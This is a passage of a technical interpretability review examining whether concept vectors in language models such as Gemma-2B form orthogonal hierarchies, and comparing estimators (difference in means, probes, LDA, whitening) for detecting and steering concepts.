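(‖ℓ_w₁‖² − ‖ℓ_w₀‖²) + (‖ℓ_w₂‖² − ‖ℓ_w₁‖²) = ‖ℓ_w₂‖² − ‖ℓ_w₀‖² = ‖ℓ_w₂ − ℓ_w₀‖².

The two innovations and their sum thus form a right-angled triangle.

### The step that depends on the inner product

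The weakest step in this proof is its use of the causal inner product. That inner product guarantees right angles only between causally separable concepts, and "animal" and "other animal ⇒ mammal" are not causally separable. The proof assumes, without deriving it, that the guarantee also holds for subordinate concepts.

Exact readouts alone do not guarantee that the innovation is orthogonal to the parent vector. Consider a vocabulary with every dog token at (2, 0), every other animal at (2, −2) and all remaining tokens at (0, 0), and let ℓ_animal = (2, 0) and ℓ_dog = (1, 1). The readout on "animal" is 4 for all animals and 0 for the rest, while the readout on "dog" is 2 for dogs and 0 for the rest. Each nonzero readout equals the squared length of its vector, as the theorem requires, but the innovation ℓ_dog − ℓ_animal = (−1, 1) is at 135 degrees to ℓ_animal. The definition of a causal inner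 product allows these coordinates because this vocabulary contains no separable concepts.

Whitening repairs the argument almost completely. Let p_w and p_z be the shares of the vocabulary that belong to the parent and the child, and suppose that both readouts are exact. Divide each concept vector by its squared length, so that the readout of members exceeds that of non-members by exactly 1. Because whitened token vectors have the identity matrix as their covariance, the dot product of the two rescaled vectors equals the covariance of the two readouts across the vocabulary. This is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, "is in the parent" and "is in the child". Every member of the child belongs to the parent, so it equals p_z − p_w p_z = p_z(1 − p_w). Converting back to the original lengths gives

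ℓ_w·ℓ_z = 1 / (p_w(1 − p_z)) and ‖ℓ_w‖² = 1 / (p_w(1 − p_w)).

The projection of the child onto the parent is therefore (1 − p_w)/(1 − p_z) times the parent's vector, and the innovation is orthogonal to the parent only if this factor is 1. If animals make up 1% of the vocabulary and mammals 0.2%, the factor is 0.992 and the cosine between the innovation and the parent is −0.004. If the parent covered half the vocabulary and the child a tenth, the cosine would be −0.27. So with whitened vectors and exact readouts, hierarchical orthogonality is a very good approximation for concepts that cover a small part of the vocabulary, but a poor one for very broad concepts.

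The same formula implies that, with exact readouts, a concept's vector gets shorter as the concept includes more tokens, up to half the vocabulary. A longer vector for "poodle" than for "animal" would therefore not mean that the model represents poodles more strongly.

### Animal, dog and cat

Suppose the whitened concept vectors are ℓ_animal = (2, 0), ℓ_dog = (2, 1) and ℓ_cat = (2, −1). The innovation of "dog" is (0, 1) and that of "cat" is (0, −1). Both have a dot product of 0 with "animal", as part (a) requires. The contrast cat ⇒ dog is (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2), which is also orthogonal to "animal", as part (b) requires.

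The vector for "dog" itself has a cosine of 0.89 with the vector for "animal", since their dot product is 4 and their lengths are √5 and 2, so the two are not orthogonal. Under hierarchical orthogonality, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a component at a right angle to it, so the cosine between parent and child is always positive. It equals the parent's length divided by the child's, here 2/√5. The child's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the parent's vector and the added component, here 5 = 4 + 1, so each child's vector is longer than its parent's.

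If the token "dog" has the vector (2, 1) and "cat" has (2, −1), adding ℓ_animal to a context embedding raises both logits by 4 and leaves the odds between them unchanged. Adding the innovation (0, 1) raises the logit of "dog" by 1 and lowers that of "cat" by 1.

The angles in the example are right, but the readouts are not exact. The token "dog" has a readout of 5 on "dog", as it should, but its readout on "cat" is 3 instead of 0. Lengthening the innovations to 2 corrects this. With ℓ_dog = (2, 2) and ℓ_cat = (2, −2), and each token at the same point as its concept's vector, "dog" has a readout of 8 on "dog" and 0 on "cat". The cosine between parent and child falls to 0.71, and the two siblings become orthogonal. This only works if all animals are dogs or cats. A horse with a first coordinate of 2 would need a second coordinate of −2 to have a readout of 0 on "dog", but 2 to have a readout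 of 0 on "cat", so the example would need a third dimension.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal use a similar two-dimensional picture, with animals and trees, in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026). They build the right angle into their model of image concepts as a condition, whereas Park and colleagues predict that it will appear in models that weren't designed to have it.

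### Siblings as polytopes

A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, has one concept vector for each value. Park and colleagues represent the category as the convex hull of these vectors, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. This hull is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube. The definition also applies to arbitrary collections such as {dog, sandwich, running}, so having a polytope does not imply that a collection is a natural category.

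They also prove that the vectors for the k values of a natural category form a simplex, a shape with k corners that do not fit into fewer than k − 1 dimensions, if the values exclude each other and the model can produce any probability distribution over them. Two values give a line segment, three a triangle and four a tetrahedron. If the vectors for three values lay on one line, no movement along that line could make the third value more likely without changing the odds between the first two, which contradicts the assumption that the model can produce any distribution. In a triangle, moving towards the third corner, perpendicular to the opposite side, makes the third value more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. The same argument extends to larger k one value at a time.

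Hierarchical orthogonality determines where the simplex lies. Each child's vector is the parent's vector plus an innovation perpendicular to it, so all siblings lie in the hyperplane perpendicular to the parent's vector at its tip. By part (c), the line from "plant" to "animal" is perpendicular to the simplex of mammals, birds and fish. Park and colleagues describe a whole hierarchy as represented by a direct sum of such shapes, so each level has its own independent set of dimensions.

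The researchers plotted this structure for Gemma-2B. WordNet divides animals into groups such as chordates and invertebrates, so they instead asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and checked the lists by hand. When they projected token vectors onto the plane defined by the fish, mammal and bird vectors, the tokens gathered near the corners of a triangle. The triangle was orthogonal to the vector for "animal".

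If k siblings surround the tip of the parent's vector symmetrically, the cosine between any two of their innovations is −1/(k − 1). This is −1 for dog and cat in the example, and −0.33 for four siblings. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured about −0.30 between sibling innovations, averaged over layers and WordNet pairs. They also measured average cosines of about 0.72 between parent and child and about 0 between innovation and parent. They represented each concept by the mean of its examples' activations. If a parent's mean is close to the average of its children's means, the innovations sum to nearly zero, which partly explains a negative cosine between siblings.

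### The WordNet experiment

To test the theory on a larger scale, Park and colleagues used their 593 noun and 364 verb synsets from WordNet and the 2,048-dimensional unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. They chose tokens that begin with a space, because these stand for whole words, and whitened the vectors. For each synset, they estimated a concept vector from 70% of the words and held out the rest. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the synset's members have a high average and a small spread.

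They then divided each word's readout by the squared length of the concept vector. On this scale, the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for all other words. For most noun synsets, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, they repeated the procedure with shuffled unembedding vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "Tuesday". The held-out words then averaged close to 0.

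The held-out words provide most of the evidence, because the method does not fix their average in advance. Training words average 1 by construction, since the method sets the length of the concept vector to their average projection, and random words average about 0 because it subtracts the mean of the vocabulary. The contrast between the held-out words and the shuffled vectors shows that members of a synset share a direction that random sets of tokens do not. However, the test is easier than it looks, because a training set may contain "dog" while the held-out set contains "dogs" and "Dog". Splitting by animal rather than by word form would show more clearly whether the vector generalises to new members.

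For the hierarchy, they calculated the cosine between each innovation and the parent's vector, ℓ_parent. WordNet isn't a perfect tree, so they chose one parent for any synset that had several, and they merged a parent with its child if it had only one. They compared the following cases:

| Vectors used | Cosine between innovation and parent |
|---|---|
| Original vectors, all words | Close to 0 |
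| Original vectors, separate 70% training sets | Close to 0 |
| Original vectors, random parent | Not close to 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | Close to 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% training sets | Not close to 0 |

The shuffled vectors have no meaningful relation to words, yet they also give a right angle when the estimates use all words. This happens because the word sets are nested, so every word that contributes to the child also contributes to the parent. Choosing the 70% of words used for training separately for each synset breaks this nesting, because some of a child's training words may not be among its parent's. The cosines from the shuffled vectors then move away from 0, while those from the original vectors stay close to it. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence that the right angle reflects meaning. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues dispute that conclusion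 in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*.

The pattern was the same for successive innovations, as in part (d), for verb synsets in Gemma, and for noun synsets in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from a different company. Nava and Wyart (2026) later repeated the analysis with Gemma-2B in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They again found innovations nearly orthogonal to the parent, and the cosines were clearly different when they shuffled the parents. The finding is therefore reproducible, at least for this model's unembedding vectors.

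### How far real vectors are from the theorem

The theorem assumes that exact vector representations exist, meaning that all members of a concept have the same readout and all other tokens share a different one. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce this. They predict that readouts will scatter around the two values, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between them. In Gemma, the readouts of held-out words do scatter around 1, and they scatter more widely if the concept vector is the plain mean of the training words.

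Exact readouts would also require unusually long token vectors. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in each of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so the average squared length of a token vector is 2,048. By the formula above, an exact vector for a concept with 50 of the 256,000 tokens would have a squared length of about 5,120. Each of the 50 token vectors would have to extend as far as the concept vector in the same direction, so its squared length would be at least 2.5 times the average. Token vectors of average length could meet this requirement only for concepts with at least 125 tokens. An exact representation is therefore unlikely for the smallest synsets in the experiment.

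Random words cannot all have a readout of exactly 0 either, because in whitened coordinates the whole vocabulary has a standard deviation of 1 along every direction. On the scale where members average 1, this standard deviation becomes 1/‖ℓ_w‖, so the spread of random words depends only on the length of the concept vector. For example, if the concept vector has a length of 10, the standard deviation is 0.1.

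With exact readouts and whitened vectors, two small concepts that share no tokens, such as birds and reptiles, should have a cosine close to 0. Park and colleagues compared the cosines between all pairs of concept vectors with the distances between the synsets in WordNet, and found that the cosines reflect sibling relations as well as parent–child relations. With shuffled vectors, only pairs with nested word sets stood out. Related concepts in Gemma therefore overlap more than they would with exact readouts, as in the first version of the dog and cat example, where the token "dog" has a readout of 3 on "cat".

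## Methods that estimate a concept vector

Researchers have to estimate every concept vector from examples, and two estimators can return very different directions for the same concept. Some estimators use activations from labelled texts and the ordinary dot product. Others, including the one Park and colleagues used for their WordNet results, use unembedding vectors and the causal inner product. The vectors also serve different purposes, and one that detects a concept reliably may barely change the model's output when added to an activation.

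### Estimators that use activations

The simplest estimator is the difference in means. To get a vector for French, a researcher runs French and English texts through the model, records the activation at one layer and token position for each text, and subtracts the English average from the French average. This requires no training, and the vector has a natural length, the distance between the two averages. But the vector contains every average difference between the two sets of texts, so if the French texts are more formal, it includes formality as well as French.

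The comparison texts determine whether a nested concept's vector includes the parent concept. Suppose the average activations are (2, 1) for texts about dogs, (2, −1) for texts about cats and (0, 0) for texts without animals, so that "animal" points along (1, 0). Subtracting the average without animals from the dog average gives (2, 1), which still has a component along "animal". Subtracting the cat average instead gives (0, 2), which is orthogonal to "animal". The choice of comparison texts alone can therefore make "dog" orthogonal to "animal".

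An average can also hide variation between examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers a model with the mean difference in activations between paired prompts. Steering worked better when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. The lengths of these differences varied little, so unreliable steering came mainly from inconsistent directions.

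A second estimator takes the first principal component of the activation differences within the same pairs. This is the unit vector v that maximizes the sum of (v·δ)² over all differences δ. Its length has no meaning, and because v and −v fit equally well, the researcher needs labels to choose the sign. The estimator fails when something other than the concept varies most. For example, if the differences are (1, 2) and (1, −2), their mean is (1, 0), but the first principal component is (0, 1), because the squared projections add up to 8 along the second coordinate and only 2 along the first. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean difference first, which is a mistake here. If all pairs have the same order, that mean is the best available estimate of the concept, and subtracting it leaves only the variation around it.

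A logistic probe learns to classify. Given activations h with labels y = 1 (concept present) or y = −1 (absent), training chooses weights w and a threshold b that minimise

the sum of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) over all examples, plus c‖w‖²,

where c is a penalty on large weights. The vector w is the concept direction. Its length depends on the penalty and on how much the two classes overlap, so subtracting one probe's weights from another's does not give a meaningful innovation.

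With fewer examples than coordinates, a probe can usually separate the training examples perfectly in infinitely many ways. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, as the penalty approaches zero, the weights then tend towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. The probe's direction also depends on the units of the coordinates. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) simulated a concept that affects only the first of two coordinates and then multiplied that coordinate by 1,000. The probe's weight on that coordinate shrank in proportion, and the probe's direction turned away from the concept, while the difference in means still pointed along the concept.

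### Estimators that use unembedding vectors

When a concept has word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", researchers can average the differences between their unembedding vectors. If a is that average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary, the estimate is

γ_W = a / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a),

a vector whose causal length is 1. Whitening before or after averaging gives the same direction, so the causal inner product only sets the length here. And because every concept gets the same length, these vectors cannot be used to calculate an innovation.

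*When Language Representations Interact* applies this method to eight European languages, using translations from a bilingual lexicon and Google Translate as pairs. The pairs are approximate because a translation may change a word's tone or range of meanings as well as its language. In Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, English–French pairs aligned clearly with their shared direction, while Dutch–Swedish pairs aligned more weakly.

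For a concept w without word pairs, such as "mammal", Park and colleagues' variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) works as follows:

1. Subtract the vocabulary mean μ from every token vector and whiten the result with Σ.
2. Calculate the mean e and the covariance matrix K of the whitened vectors of the concept's members.
3. Replace K by K* = (1 − ρ)K + ρtI, where t is the average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a number between 0 and 1.
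4. Calculate K*⁻¹e and scale it to length 1. Call the result u.
5. Set the length to the members' average projection onto u: ℓ_w = (u·e)u.

Step 4 starts from the members' mean and reduces the weight of directions along which the members vary. Non-members affect the result only through μ and Σ, whereas textbook LDA also uses the spread among non-members.

Step 3 is called shrinkage. Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 method chooses ρ from the data, with more shrinkage when the sample covariance is less reliable. A synset with 50 words leaves 35 for training, and 35 vectors vary in at most 34 directions of Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional space, so the matrix K has no inverse. Park and colleagues write their formula with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts K only in the directions where the vectors vary and is zero in all others.

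Without shrinkage, this could discard the concept. In the four-word vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", the whitened vectors for "queen" and "reine" are (0.45, −1.34) and (1.34, 0.45). Their mean is (0.89, −0.45), and their difference is orthogonal to it, so the pseudo-inverse gives an estimate of (0, 0) for "female". With shrinkage, K* has an ordinary inverse and the estimate is (0.89, −0.45), which gives both female words a readout of 1 and the male words a readout of −1.

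For the smallest synsets, K* is a multiple of the identity in at least 2,014 of the 2,048 dimensions, so the LDA vector is the class mean with up to 34 directions scaled down. The amount of scaling depends on ρ, which Ledoit and Wolf's method chooses on the assumption that the examples are independent. Examples such as "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" are not independent, so the method may overestimate how reliable K is and shrink it too little. The average projection u·e cannot exceed the length of e, so the LDA vector is never longer than the class mean, and an innovation calculated from LDA vectors generally differs from one calculated from means.

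### Three covariance matrices

Papers on concept vectors use "whitening" for operations with at least three different matrices:

| Covariance of | What whitening with it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| All unembedding vectors (Σ) | Spreads the vocabulary equally in all directions and turns the dot product into the estimated causal inner product | The model |
| The members of one class (S, or K after whitening with Σ) | Spreads the members equally, which gives less weight to directions in which they differ | The model and the concept |
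| The activations at one layer (C) | Spreads the activations equally in all directions | The model, the layer and the texts |

The class covariance is useful for finding a detector but not for comparing concepts. Whitening "animal" with the covariance of animal words and "dog" with that of dog words would put the two vectors in different coordinate systems, so the angle between them would be meaningless. Park and colleagues therefore use each class covariance only to choose a direction, and they measure all angles in the coordinates that Σ defines.

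The activation covariance C generally gives a different transformation of context embeddings from Σ, though the two matrices are easy to confuse because both describe a whole space. At the last layer, Σ^(1/2) is the transformation that matches the causal inner product, while C^(−1/2) whitens the context embeddings. These transformations agree, up to scale, only if C is proportional to Σ⁻¹. If contexts and tokens both vary strongly along some direction, Σ^(1/2) stretches it and C^(−1/2) compresses it. There is no theorem that whitening with C makes causally separable concepts orthogonal.

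LDA on activations uses a within-class version of C, which averages the covariance of the examples with the concept and the covariance of those without it. It also needs regularisation, since a layer has thousands of coordinates and a dataset may have fewer examples. Sadeghi and Becker add λ times the identity matrix to the covariance matrix before inverting it. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so the same λ would dominate one covariance matrix and hardly affect the other. They therefore set λ relative to each model's average variance.

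### How whitening changes readouts

Whitening affects LDA and the difference in means differently. The two derivations below are original to this report and do not come from the papers.

Let m be a concept's mean unembedding vector minus μ, and let S be the covariance of its members before whitening. LDA without whitening gives the weights S⁻¹m, so a token's readout is m·S⁻¹(γ − μ). Whitening with A = Σ^(−1/2) turns the mean into Am and the covariance into ASA. The new weights are

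(ASA)⁻¹Am = A⁻¹S⁻¹m,

and the token's new readout is

(A⁻¹S⁻¹m)·A(γ − μ) = m·S⁻¹(γ − μ),

exactly as before. Dividing all readouts by the members' average, as Park and colleagues do, preserves this equality. Without shrinkage, a good separation between animals and other words is therefore no evidence for the causal inner product, because LDA in the original coordinates would separate them equally well.

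Whitening changes the angles between LDA vectors. For two weight vectors r₁ and r₂, the inner product is r₁·r₂ before whitening and r₁ᵀΣr₂ afterwards, which is the covariance of the two readouts across the vocabulary. In the four-word vocabulary, the weight vector (1, −1) recovers gender without error and (0, 1) recovers language without error. Their cosine is −0.71 before whitening and 0 afterwards, because gender and language are uncorrelated across the four words.

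This derivation requires S to have an inverse, which takes at least 2,049 members in Gemma-2B. Smaller concepts need shrinkage, and shrinkage breaks the equality. Adding a multiple of the identity in whitened coordinates has the same effect as adding a multiple of Σ in the original ones:

(1 − ρ)ASA + ρtI = A((1 − ρ)S + ρtΣ)A.

Whitening before LDA pulls the class covariance towards that of the vocabulary, while LDA in the original coordinates pulls it towards a spherical covariance. This choice can affect the result more for smaller synsets.

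For the difference in means, whitening changes the readout even with unlimited data. The vector m already has the same direction as the members' mean minus the non-members' mean. Before whitening, a token's readout is m·(γ − μ). Whitening turns m into Σ^(−1/2)m and γ − μ into Σ^(−1/2)(γ − μ), so the readout becomes

m·Σ⁻¹(γ − μ).

In the four-word vocabulary, m is (1.41, 0) for "female". The readouts change as follows:

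| Token | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| king | −4 | −1 |
| queen | 0 | 1 |
| roi | 0 | −1 |
| reine | 4 | 1 |

Before whitening, the difference in means does not separate "queen" from "roi", because the variation between English and French overlaps with gender. Whitening removes this overlap and gives the female words in both languages the same readout. With heavy shrinkage, LDA approaches the whitened difference in means, up to scale, if the researcher whitened first, and the unwhitened one otherwise.

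### Detecting a concept and writing it

A detector can improve its accuracy by cancelling signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, while the topic of the text adds varying multiples of (1, 1). The detector (1, −1) detects the concept and is unaffected by the topic. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would also lower its second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. If topics are balanced across the examples with and without the concept, the difference in means is (1, 0), the change the concept makes.

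Haufe and colleagues described this distinction for brain imaging in 2014. They called the detector's weights a filter and the change that the signal makes a pattern, and showed that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives its pattern. For LDA on activations, Sadeghi and Becker write this out. Let Δ be the difference in means, C_W the within-class covariance and π the share of examples with the concept. The full covariance is C = C_W + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, and the LDA filter is C_W⁻¹Δ. Therefore

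C·C_W⁻¹Δ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔᵀC_W⁻¹Δ)Δ,

which is a multiple of the difference in means.

A linear probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine similarity between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference in means had a median cosine similarity of 0.99, as expected from the algebra.

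Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images themselves, so they could compare the difference in means and the weights of a linear classifier with a known direction. For example, they added printed timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions and trained image classifiers on them. For each image, the true direction was the activation with the timestamp minus the activation without it. In every convolutional layer of one network, the difference in means aligned better with the true direction than the linear classifier's weights did, but the linear classifier was better at separating images with and without the concept. The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations.

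Sadeghi and Becker tested whether language models show the same split when steered. They varied λ to create a continuous range of directions from nearly pure LDA to the difference in means. They used each direction to detect and steer truthfulness and positive sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For a fair comparison, they set each direction's steering strength so that all of them changed next-word predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

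At the main layer, the best steering vector was never the best detector and was always closer to the difference in means. Across ten layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger steering effect than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

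With unembedding vectors, the two estimators switch roles. LDA gives weights r that detect which tokens belong to a concept. Adding r to a context embedding changes each token's logit by that token's readout, up to a constant, so the vector that detects animal words also makes the model more likely to write them. The class mean m detects the concept in a context, because its product with λ(x) is the average logit of the concept's tokens minus the average logit of the whole vocabulary. Steering with m requires multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ first, as with word pairs.

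| Estimator and data | What the vector does without conversion |
|---|---|
| Difference in means of activations | Writes the concept |
| First principal component of activation differences | Writes the concept, if the concept varies most and the sign is right |
| Logistic probe or LDA on activations | Detects the concept in an activation |
| Averaged word pairs or class mean of unembedding vectors | Detects the concept in a context embedding |
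| LDA on unembedding vectors | Detects the concept's tokens, and writes the concept when added to a context embedding |

The table uses the model's original coordinates, so the whitened LDA vector ℓ_w must first be converted to r = Σ^(−1/2)ℓ_w. In whitened coordinates, an exact ℓ_w serves both purposes, but an estimated ℓ_w may serve one better than the other.

### AxBench and later comparisons

The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) tests estimators of both kinds on the same concepts. It includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's encoder detects a feature, and its decoder holds the vector that writes it. The main comparison covers 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher readout than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

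In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the vector is active. Another language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The benchmark scores each concept separately, so a "dog" vector could do well whether or not it contained "animal".

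| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | Not compared here | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. This fits the distinction between detecting and writing, but all three kinds of vector steered much less effectively than a prompt.

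Later work has mainly revised the SAE results. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. Few features are both. Input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones, so choosing a feature by the texts that activate it often selects a poor steering vector. They instead amplified each feature after a neutral prompt and kept it only if this made its associated words more likely. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the steering scores were:

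| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, from *AxBench* | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, from *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, from Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with the strictest filter, from Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter explains only part of this improvement. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 without it, so something else in the setup must have changed the result. Arad and colleagues took the difference-in-means scores from the original benchmark rather than remeasuring them. Their filter also discards features, and probably removes the concepts that are hardest to steer as a result. The table therefore does not show that SAE features steer better than a difference in means on the same concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports that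 selecting features by their effect on the model's token probabilities raised steering scores in all three models tested.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the features' automatic descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag that best fitted its activity and tuned each feature's steering strength separately. On several forums, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so some of the gain in SAE steering may come from simpler concepts. Some answers that matched the requested concept received a concept score of 0, which suggests that the judge also adds errors.

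The difference in means has had fewer new tests. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses the same scoring for steering text towards the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals from remembering to creating. For the level "understand", CAA scored 0.752. Directly optimising the change to the model's dense vectors raised the score to 0.907, and optimising it through sparse features raised it to 0.950.

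## What Euclidean and causal methods each preserve

Comparing the dot product with the causal inner product is informative only for properties that depend on the choice of inner product. Right angles, lengths and most cosines do, but the average of several vectors does not. This matters for hierarchies because averaging alone can produce some of the patterns that researchers have measured in them.

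### Separable concepts in LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B

The theory predicts that the causal inner product of two separable concepts is zero. It predicts the same for the dot product only if the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions. Park and colleagues compared the two inner products on their 27 concepts. They estimated each concept's direction using 4 to 63 word pairs, scaled it to length 1, and drew heatmaps of the absolute inner products between all pairs of concepts.

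In LLaMA-2, most causal inner products between concept directions were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks of similar concepts, such as verb endings and languages, many of which are not causally separable and so need not be orthogonal. Capitalisation was an exception because it can vary independently of language, yet its direction overlapped with those for English/French, French/German and German/Spanish, though not French/Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns, while French and Spanish have similar conventions. If so, a random token's capitalisation is not independent of its language, contrary to the assumption used to estimate the causal inner product.

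The dot product worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, where it also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. But many of these concepts falsely overlapped with word frequency, the contrast between common and rarer synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". Their dot products with the frequency direction were high, while their causal inner products with it were much smaller. This is probably because frequency accounts for much of the variation across the vocabulary, which whitening scales down.

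The dot product also did not show the overlap that should exist between language pairs that share a language. If English, French and German form an equilateral triangle, the steps from English to French and from French to German have a cosine of −0.5. If Spanish is equally far from all three, the step from English to French is orthogonal to the step from German to Spanish. The causal heatmap roughly matched this pattern. English/French had high absolute values with French/German and French/Spanish, and a value near zero with German/Spanish. Under the dot product, all three values were low.

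Park and colleagues added Gemma-2B in a revised version of the paper. In this model, the dot product no longer reflected the meaning of the concepts, but the causal inner product still did. They suggest that the origin of Gemma's unembedding space may be meaningful because the model also uses the unembedding vectors to embed input tokens. However, the origin cancels out when one word's vector is subtracted from another's, so it cannot directly affect these heatmaps. Sharing the vectors could still affect the heatmaps by changing the shape of the vectors' covariance.

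The causal inner product does better in these tests, slightly in LLaMA-2 and clearly in Gemma-2B. Park and colleagues published heatmaps rather than average values, so the evidence is visual. Some of the orthogonality may also come from noise. A direction estimated from four or five word pairs is imprecise, and independent errors in two directions pull their cosine towards zero under either inner product. The Gemma-2B result matters most for hierarchies because the main WordNet experiment used the same model. Directions that are orthogonal in that experiment after whitening may well not be orthogonal under the dot product.

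### Languages that are separable only in part

Languages are a harder test because they fall into families of related languages. *When Language Representations Interact* examines all 28 pairs among eight languages, four Germanic (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese), plus three non-linguistic concepts. The experiments used Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B.

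Under the causal inner product, most pairs of language contrasts that shared no language were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions tended to follow linguistic similarity, and contrasts involving German again overlapped with capitalisation. Being nearly orthogonal does not make these contrasts separable under the 2023 definition. For example, separating English/French from German/Spanish would require a word to be both French and Spanish, which is impossible.

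Distances between languages provide a better explanation. Let E, F, G and S be the vectors for English, French, German and Spanish. For any inner product,

(F − E)·(S − G) = ½(‖F − G‖² + ‖E − S‖² − ‖F − S‖² − ‖E − G‖²).

The two positive terms are squared distances between families, and the two negative terms are squared distances within them. If all four languages are equally far apart, the terms cancel and the contrasts are orthogonal. If languages are closer within families than between them, the cosine is positive. For example, with a squared distance of 2 within families and 3 between them, the cosine is 1/3.

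Contrasts that share no language therefore cannot all be orthogonal if the languages group strongly into families. The models fall between strong grouping and full orthogonality, with most cosines near zero but some overlap between related languages. Of the 378 possible pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language, and these should have a cosine of about 0.5 in absolute value even if all languages are equally far apart.

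A test on Wikipedia texts shows that some of the overlap does not depend on the inner product. The researchers multiplied unembedding directions by the context embeddings of French and Spanish texts, a product that is the same in every coordinate system. As expected, directions involving French or Spanish clearly separated the texts, and the male/female direction did not. But the direction from Italian to Portuguese also separated them to some extent, so it carries information about French and Spanish.

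Within each family, the vectors for the four languages formed a tetrahedron roughly orthogonal to the family's own vector, as the theory of hierarchies predicts. The tetrahedron is weak evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form one. The distances are more informative, since the vectors for linguistically closer languages lay closer together. The paper states that the causal inner product reduces the overlap between languages, but it doesn't show the same heatmaps under the dot product, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The results cover only Indo-European languages written in the Latin alphabet.

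### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues object that the causal inner product makes the vectors for opposites such as joy and sadness look nearly orthogonal. Most people would expect these vectors to point in opposite directions.

Whether two opposites have a negative cosine depends on how much weight the inner product gives to what they have in common. Suppose that joy is (1, 1) and sadness is (1, −1), where the first coordinate measures how emotional a word is and the second how pleasant. The cosine changes with the weight of the first coordinate:

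| Weight of the first coordinate | Cosine between joy and sadness |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 |

The model is the same in all three rows. If "emotion" is (1, 0), the innovations of joy and sadness are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1 under every inner product. The vectors for two opposites can therefore be orthogonal even though the parts that distinguish them point in opposite directions.

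According to Golechha et al., Park et al., who introduced the causal inner product, replied that some contexts, such as "She was overcome with", should make both "joy" and "sad" more likely. On this view, joy and sadness can vary separately, so there is no reason to expect a negative cosine. This fits exact readouts, under which any two small concepts that share no tokens are nearly orthogonal in whitened coordinates.

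The reply is consistent, but joy and bicycles would then have a cosine near zero as well. Under such an inner product, the angle between two vectors cannot distinguish opposites from unrelated concepts. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes opposites as the positive and negative sides of one axis rather than two orthogonal directions. It also points out that orthogonality's only precise consequence is that a component along one direction does not affect the readout along the other. Two concepts with orthogonal directions may still be logically related, or depend on each other in the data or inside the model.

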